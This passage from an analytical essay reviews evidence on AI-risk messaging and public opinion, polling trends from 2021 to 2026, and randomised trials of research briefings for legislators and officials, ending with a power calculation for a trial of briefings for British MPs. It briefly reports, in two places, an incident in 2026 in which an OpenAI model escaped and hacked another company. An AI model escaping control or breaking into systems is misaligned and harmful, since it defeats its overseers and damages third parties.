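Five of the six estimates in the last three rows are positive, though they should be negative if the objection were right about public opinion. The only estimate that clearly remains significant after the correction is an increase. The one negative estimate, a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, narrowly misses significance (adjusted P = 0.051). The larger Study 3 did not reproduce this fall, and the two studies' estimates average to a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. But Study 3 had no British participants, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

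People in every group also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. These results give little support to critics who fear that a few alarming headlines will make voters forget about bias and job losses. The paper's title is a bit too confident, though. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's press release, where she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

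The experiments can't show what years of such headlines would do. Ratings are also a weak test of distraction, because participants can rate every danger as serious, whereas a minister has limited time to divide among them. The second claim, about legislators' time, press coverage and research money, remains open, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also notes. The cases in earlier sections are mixed. The 2026 International AI Safety Report dropped bias and privacy, but the European Union added duties for the most powerful models to a law that still deals mostly with present harms. Researchers could test the claim by counting parliamentary questions, articles and grants about algorithmic bias before and after May 2023, though they would have to allow for ChatGPT's effect on all three.

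### Jobs, children and weapons

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI risk, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four messages was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last overall. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six. Weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to a national security message, had modest appeal and did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

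This method ranks messages but doesn't measure whether any of them changes minds. The least popular message might still persuade people, and the most popular one might only repeat what they already believe. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, and they argue for a strategy as well as reporting a test. Their focus groups complicate that strategy, because people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

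Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a statement in which a fictitious politician predicted that AI and automation would destroy jobs, would create jobs, or might do both. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, which required more attention than people give most political speeches.

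In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement about jobs raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But the pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition, and the other two reduced it by about three points.

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, which most message tests don't do. They found that the groups no longer differed in demand for intervention. If the four groups were about equal in size, the standard error of a difference would be roughly 2.5 points, so the follow-up would probably have detected an effect as large as the original 6.7 points but could easily have missed one of two or three. An American election and the fall of the German government also took place between the two surveys.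 Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a single message will change how people vote a year later.

There is less evidence on arguments about extinction itself. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* describes a survey of about 570 people whose average estimate of the risk rose by only 1.3% after they read arguments for it. When they also saw counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The estimates depended partly on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button. This account is a machine-written summary of an informal survey, so the figures are only a rough guide. The 1.3% rise was smaller than the six-point rise at Harvard, where people had listened to Soares for an hour.

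### The messenger, the medium and a real incident

ControlAI opens its briefings with a list of famous signatories because it thinks the messenger matters. An experiment by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gives this idea little support. They showed 2,142 Americans a positive or negative text about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet. A control group read neither text. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and by 30 when attributed to a news outlet. The positive text raised it by about 20 points with either source. The messenger affected only one of the many outcomes, a preference about fridges.

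However, the contrast between messengers was weak because the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings. No participant heard from a Nobel laureate, a campaigner or someone like Coxon, who had given up shares to leave the company he was criticising.

Brodeur and colleagues also found that the negative text, which covered only energy and emissions, lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by about ten points. This is further evidence against the distraction objection, at least for public opinion. People seem to have a general attitude towards AI, so bad news about one part of it also worsens their view of the rest.

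None of these experiments compared a text with a video or a meeting. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the main task of their own job. The videos affected support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. No group read the same information, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect was due to the medium.

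In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped and hacked another company, which gave campaigners a real incident to cite. In July and August, the research firm Engagious played messages to conservative and liberal focus groups, while participants turned dials to show their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then describing the OpenAI incident, and only then turning to future catastrophe. This is more of a hypothesis than a finding, because focus groups are small and Engagious did not randomise who heard which argument. If it is right, talking about present harms makes warnings about the future easier to believe, and campaigns on present and future harms could help each other. It would also mean that Trippenbach and colleagues tested extinction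 messages under worse conditions, nine months before campaigners could cite the escape.

### How opinion moved, 2021 to 2026

Pollsters word their questions differently, which makes it hard to track change by comparing their polls. But the Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same question since 2021, about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in the summer of 2023 and 50% in June 2025. Nearly all the increase came in the months after ChatGPT's release. The pause letter and the extinction statement appeared in the same months and may also have contributed.

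Pew's total has been flat since 2023, but concern fell by nine points among Republicans and rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of voters were extremely or very concerned in December 2025, up seven points from two years earlier. Both trends could be real, since Pew measures the balance between worry and excitement, while Fox measures how strong the worry is.

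Support for particular rules can also fall. Researchers at the University of Maryland survey people after showing them the best arguments on each side. In their surveys, support for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons fell from 81% in 2024 to 74% in 2025, according to CISSM, the university's security studies centre.

Polls from autumn 2026 found widespread worry about AI but don't establish how much of it was new. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that, in the AP-NORC poll mentioned earlier, about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% called AI bad for society (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). But in July 2023, 72% of voters already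 wanted AI to slow down, according to a YouGov poll reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The best evidence of a change in September 2026 is still David Shor's data on salience. These results suggest that the alarm that month made people pay more attention to a danger most of them already believed in.

Opinion also became more partisan. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in 2024 Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies, and that two years later Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. Although that is a majority of both parties, Battiston and colleagues' finding that messages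 about AI do not polarise people dates from 2024 and may no longer hold.

### How wording produces high agreement

In the July 2023 poll, about three-quarters of Americans in both parties agreed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In October 2026, after far more alarming news, 33% told Ipsos that there was a high risk of human extinction from AI. The lower figure probably reflects the question's wording rather than less worry, since someone who thinks the chance is 1% can agree that AI "could eventually" threaten humanity but not that the risk is "high".

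Responses depend just as much on the alternative offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 63% preferred an outright ban to no regulation. Only 21% chose a ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was a less drastic option. A campaigner could quote the first figure and a company lobbyist the second, both from the same respondents. The institute favours a cautious approach to AI, but it published both results.

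In December 2025, Fox asked voters to choose between careful AI development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. To understand what voters want, a politician needs both this result and that of a CBS and YouGov poll from the following September. When that poll asked about competition separately, most Americans said that the United States must develop AI faster than China (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*). They wanted AI to slow down, but very few wanted to stop it.

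Some proposals get very high support because respondents don't have to give anything up. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The pollster David Byler explains in Mountain Media News' *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* that most people don't work in AI, so they see some benefit in regulating it and no downside. Their answers might change if the question mentioned a more expensive phone or a delayed medical treatment. Even when the question mentions no downside, stronger wording lowers support. In a poll described in Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, only 58% agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI.

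A conjoint experiment deals with some of these problems by making people choose between packages of features, which forces them to make trade-offs. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method in seven countries and found that people on average preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was strongest for military AI. So leading questions don't fully explain public support for regulation, though they often do explain the 80% and 90% figures in press releases.

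### From agreement to votes

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems matter more, especially climate change. Many people who agreed may have thought the same, since they could agree with the statement without ranking the problems.

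In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of the researchers behind *From Catastrophic to Concrete* work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people see AI as one part of a wider set of pressures on their lives. A voter who fears for her job may therefore vote on the economy and never mention AI, even if AI is part of what worries her.

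In a survey by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition on AI and automation, but only about 3% signed one when they got a link at the end. Voting on the issue is harder than signing a petition because a voter needs a party to vote for, and few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling AI. In May 2026, two-thirds of Americans told CBS and YouGov that government policy would probably or certainly not ensure appropriate use of AI (CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*).

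Politicians had their own reasons to stay quiet about AI. Battiston and colleagues argue that parties look for issues that divide voters, and that AI did not divide them in 2024. Nobody knew who would gain or lose from AI in the long run, so parties could not tell which voters to court. By autumn 2026 both conditions were changing, which may help explain why more candidates talked about AI.

The fight over state AI laws is the best case for the view that public opinion moves legislators. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on these laws from a budget bill, and in December Congress left a similar measure out of the annual defence law. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group, had polled voters on such proposals in June, September and November and found overwhelming opposition in both parties. Its headlines gave the margin as nine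 to one in one case and three to one in another, and wording may explain much of the difference. Senators could have read these polls, but they had also heard from Republican governors, state attorneys general and child safety groups, any of whom could have changed their votes regardless of the polls. Despite the public opposition, Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws that same December.

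## Trials of research briefings with legislators and officials

A few researchers have randomised briefings for people who hold office and recorded what they did over the following months. The main trials concern veterans' benefits, children's services and tax collection. Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff have tested how to interest American state legislators in AI policy, but that is a much broader subject than losing control of AI. Anyone judging whether briefings on superintelligence work has to reason from other subjects, where the evidence is usually better and the opposition weaker.

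### Veterans' bills in a state legislature

The trial most like an ordinary briefing took place in an American state legislature. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, studied 76 legislators and 16 bills on veterans' affairs. He picked four of the bills at random for each legislator. A staffer from the legislature's Veterans Caucus then met the legislator alone and explained what problem each bill addressed, what it would cost and how it would change the law. The other twelve bills served as the comparison, so every legislator was briefed on some bills and not on others.

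Zelizer found that legislators cosponsored (formally added their names to) 13.5% of the bills the staffer had discussed with them, compared with 8.1% of the other bills. The difference is 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from 1.1 to 9.6. Zelizer calls this a 60% increase, which is correct but makes the effect sound larger than it was. Based on the figures in his dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), 76 meetings produced about 16 extra cosponsorships, or one for every five meetings.

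The conditions were also unusually favourable. All 76 legislators accepted a meeting. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and no committee specialised in veterans' issues, so legislators had few other sources of information. Of the six bills that reached the floor, only one drew any votes against. By contrast, a legislator who hears about superintelligence will probably also hear from companies that a ban would hand the future to China.

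One bill in Zelizer's trial contained a serious drafting error, and the briefings on it were critical. The sponsor corrected the error before the vote, but legislators who had attended a briefing on the bill were still about 17 points less likely to vote for it (standard error 8.9). Zelizer warns that he singled out this bill after the fact, so the result is tentative. If it holds, legislators respond to the content of a briefing and not just to the attention, and a company lobbyist who finds a flaw in an AI bill could lower support for it even if the sponsor fixes the flaw.

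The briefings worked mainly on legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. Zelizer is cautious about this result because he could not randomise how sympathetic legislators were. If AI is similar, briefings will do more to get sympathisers to declare their support than to convert sceptics, and could widen the gap between the two groups. That may be enough for campaigners while they are building a list of supporters, but passing a law usually requires some sceptics' votes.

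### Colleagues and messengers

Zelizer ran a second experiment with 81 legislators and another 16 bills, partly to learn whether legislators pass on what they hear. Most shared an office suite with a colleague. Combining the two experiments, he found that a legislator's own briefing raised cosponsorship by 4.5 points (standard error 1.9), while an officemate's briefing raised it by 3.5 (standard error 1.6). If both had a briefing on the same bill, the increase was 11.8 points (standard error 2.9).

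About 79% of the effect therefore seemed to pass from one officemate to the other. That figure is a ratio of two imprecise estimates, so the true share could be much lower or higher. The effect on officemates appeared only for bills that reached the floor, where it was 8.6 points, compared with 0.3 points for bills that died in committee. Legislators seem to ask a colleague's opinion when a floor vote is near. Few AI bills have reached the floor, so the effect of a briefing may spread less than ControlAI hopes until a vote approaches.

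*When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019), a summary for the London School of Economics, describes legislatures as groups of interdependent decision-makers. A small campaign can therefore influence legislators it never meets, but this also makes it harder for researchers to keep a control group unaffected by the briefings.

In the second experiment, an advocate from a veterans' organisation, rather than the caucus staffer, briefed some of the legislators, apparently with little effect. *Limits of Lobbying*, which covers four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, found that a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate advocate or professional lobbyists did. Among the public, Brodeur and colleagues found that it hardly mattered whether a scientist or a news outlet delivered the message.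 Legislators may pay more attention to the source because so many of their visitors want something.

ControlAI's staff openly describe themselves as advocates. If these results carry over, their 45-minute briefing on superintelligence might have more effect if a parliamentary library researcher gave it. But the researcher would also present the case against a ban and would not ask for a signature.

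### Matching researchers with congressional offices

In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) report a trial of their programme, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, with 96 offices in the US Congress. Staff first asked each office in the programme what it was working on in child and family policy, then matched it with researchers who knew the subject. They also arranged meetings and helped the researchers answer requests, for example by writing a factsheet or commenting on a draft bill. Offices in the control group received publicly available research material.

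In the six months after the programme began, offices in the trial introduced 405 bills on children and families, 108 of which contained language about research. Crowley and colleagues report that "23.30% more" of the offices in the programme introduced a bill with such language. They found no difference in whether offices introduced bills on children and families at all, which makes sense because the programme was meant to change the content of bills.

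The size of this effect is unclear. Overall, 65.22% of offices introduced at least one bill with research language, which is consistent with 60 of 92 offices. Assuming the two groups were equal in size, the rates were about 77% and 54% if "23.30% more" means percentage points, or about 72% and 58% if it means a relative increase. The standard error of the difference is close to ten points either way, so the gap is about 2.4 standard errors on the first interpretation but only 1.4 on the second, which could easily be due to chance. The main text gives no margin of error. A member of the team later wrote in Social Science Space's *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024) that legislators had introduced 23% more bills, which describes the number of bills rather than the share of offices that introduced one.

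Crowley and colleagues also surveyed congressional staff. Those in the programme valued research for understanding issues 7% more than the control group did (p = 0.04). The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they valued research for developing or defending a particular policy.

A bill counted as using research if it cited findings or merely called for a study. On AI, such a count would be weak evidence that anyone had accepted a researcher's argument. One bill could cite Kokotajlo to support a pause and another could cite Narayanan and Kapoor to oppose one, and both would count equally.

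The programme also did no lobbying. Penn State, where it is based, says the programme provides evidence, not opinions. A member of the team writes in Penn State's *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence* that legislators generally trust university researchers more than lobbyists and think tanks, and that researchers are most credible when they are not pushing an agenda. MIT's introduction to AI for congressional staff could follow this model fairly easily. It is harder for someone like Nate Soares, who believes superintelligence would kill everyone and can hardly present the evidence as though it had no implications for policy.

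### Brazilian mayors and tax letters

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a briefing changed a policy in force, which neither American trial did. The study took place in Brazil, where mayors can adopt many policies themselves. Researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a convention in 2016 and invited them to a 45-minute session on research about reminder letters to taxpayers. Studies elsewhere had found that these letters made people more likely to pay. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% came.

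Researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and reached 81% of them. The callers did not know which mayors had been invited. About 32% of the control group used reminders. Attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 21, so the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Averaged over all invited mayors, whether or not they attended, the increase was about four points (0.379 × 10.3).

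The policy was close to ideal for a trial. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, they bring in money, and a mayor can simply order them. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that briefings might not have the same effect on costlier or more sensitive policies. They also had randomised studies to show the mayors, including one from Peru in which simple letters raised compliance by 10%. Researchers can't offer ministers similar evidence for a ban on superintelligence, because they can't randomly assign governments to adopt one.

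The Brazilian result is therefore more relevant to the modest requests on the AI agenda than to the ambitious ones. Screening orders for synthetic DNA or creating a form for reporting AI incidents costs little and, unlike a treaty, does not depend on a minister's view of extinction. More encouragingly, the mayors' municipalities still differed more than a year later, whereas Battiston and colleagues could find no effect of their messages on voters after about two months. Once a town hall has started sending letters, it can continue even if nobody remembers the research.

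### How officials update their beliefs

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, to guess how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, then showed them the result of a real study. On average, officials moved their guesses about a third of the way towards the study's result, though about a quarter did not change theirs at all. They gave more weight to larger studies. On average, they were also willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see a result.

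Officials would be right to treat forecasts about AI differently from study results. Ord's one-in-ten estimate isn't based on a sample, and an official who has learned to prefer large studies may reasonably give it little weight. She could still accept that the danger is possible and worth insuring against, but she would have to rely on argument because there is no measurement.

According to Hjort and colleagues, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that policymakers responded more strongly to good news about a programme than to bad news, and so ended up too optimistic. Hjort and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Brazil and did not find it, but their estimate for the larger studies was very imprecise. They also asked about different programmes than Vivalt and Coville did, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

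If Vivalt and Coville are right, and the pattern extends from aid programmes to technology, ministers will respond more to a company's growth forecast than to a scientist's warning. The same optimism could make them too confident in a safety test that a campaigner recommends. Both extensions are speculative, because learning that a programme works less well than expected is rather different from learning that a new technology might kill people.

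### What local American officials thought of AI in 2022 and 2023

A briefing's effect also depends on what the audience already thinks. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed elected officials in American counties, towns and cities. They had 524 respondents in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. They drew a new sample each time, so they can't say whether any individual changed their mind.

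| Share of officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is about six times its standard error, so chance does not plausibly explain it. A change in the party mix doesn't explain it either, because the second sample contained slightly more Republicans. Like Pew's polls from the same period, the survey cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from that of the 2023 statements.

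Officials became more pessimistic about AI in general, but their views on particular effects, such as surveillance or job losses, did not change significantly. Each person answered only some of the questions about particular effects, which made small changes hard to detect. The question about the period to 2100 was also part of a survey experiment, so what respondents had just read may have influenced their answers.

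Combining both years, just over half of officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. Many officials therefore seem to need briefings, but 57% also thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, and people who expect no such decisions have little reason to spend an hour learning about AI. These figures come from local officials three years before OpenAI's agents broke into another company, so they are a baseline and a poor guide to what members of Congress believed in late 2026.

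### A trial with 650 members of Parliament

If a campaign randomised its own invitations, it could measure how its briefings affect British MPs without relying on evidence from Brazilian mayors. For example, a researcher could draw 325 names at random from the 650 members of the House of Commons. ControlAI would invite those MPs to a briefing and not contact the other 325 for a year. Someone who had not seen the list would then search the parliamentary record for speeches and questions about superintelligence. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, similarly studied how state legislators used research in public discourse.

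Imagine that 2% of uninvited MPs raise the subject, which is six or seven people, and 6% of invited MPs do, which is 19 or 20. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 325 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 325) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. The gap would have to reach about three points to count as statistically significant. If the true gap is four, luck will push the observed gap below three about a quarter of the time. The trial therefore has about a 74% chance of detecting a briefing that triples the number of MPs who speak up, and slightly less with the exact tests that suit such small numbers.

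That calculation assumes that 6% is the result when every invited MP accepts and nobody in the other group hears about the briefing. Zelizer's legislators all accepted, but their briefings came from their own institution. In Brazil, fewer than four in ten of those invited came. Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, offered state legislators information on public opinion and concluded that most did not care to learn it. The table shows how much statistical power the trial loses if a briefing affects only those who attend, or if half of its effect spreads to uninvited MPs.

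| Situation | Uninvited MPs who raise it | Invited MPs who raise it | Standard error (points) | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accept, nobody talks | 2% | 6% | 1.5 | 74% |
| Half accept | 2% | 4% | 1.3 | 32% |
| A quarter accept | 2% | 3% | 1.2 | 13% |
| All accept, half the effect leaks | 4% | 6% | 1.7 | 22% |
| Half accept, half the effect leaks | 3% | 4% | 1.4 | 11% |

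The briefing has exactly the same effect on an MP who attends in each of these cases, so a null result in the last trial would not show that briefings don't work. When only a quarter of MPs accept, the gap must reach about 2.4 points to be significant. That is more than twice its true size, so any significant result in favour of briefings would exaggerate their effect.

A researcher would need about 7,600 legislators, slightly more than all the state legislators in America, to have an 80% chance of detecting the one-point gap that results when a quarter of those invited accept. News could also make a gap harder to detect, even if it reached both groups equally. If a summer like that of 2026 led 20% of uninvited MPs and 24% of invited ones to raise the subject, the chance of detecting that four-point gap would be about 23%.

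Better designs recover some of the lost statistical power. ControlAI could find MPs who are willing to meet, then randomly choose who gets a briefing now and who waits a year. If a quarter of the House agreed, the chance of detecting the effect would be about 26%, double the 13% in the table. To limit the effect of briefed MPs passing information to unbriefed ones, a researcher could randomise whole groups of MPs who work closely together, though this leaves fewer units to compare. Zelizer's approach of using each legislator for several comparisons works well when there are 16 bills to explain, but Westminster has seldom had more than one bill on superintelligence.

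A trial would almost certainly detect an effect on signatures. Nearly half of the parliamentarians ControlAI briefs sign its statement, so even if only a quarter of invited MPs accepted, about 12% of the invited group would sign, compared with 2% of the other group. But this result would mostly confirm that politicians are more likely to sign a statement when someone asks them in person.
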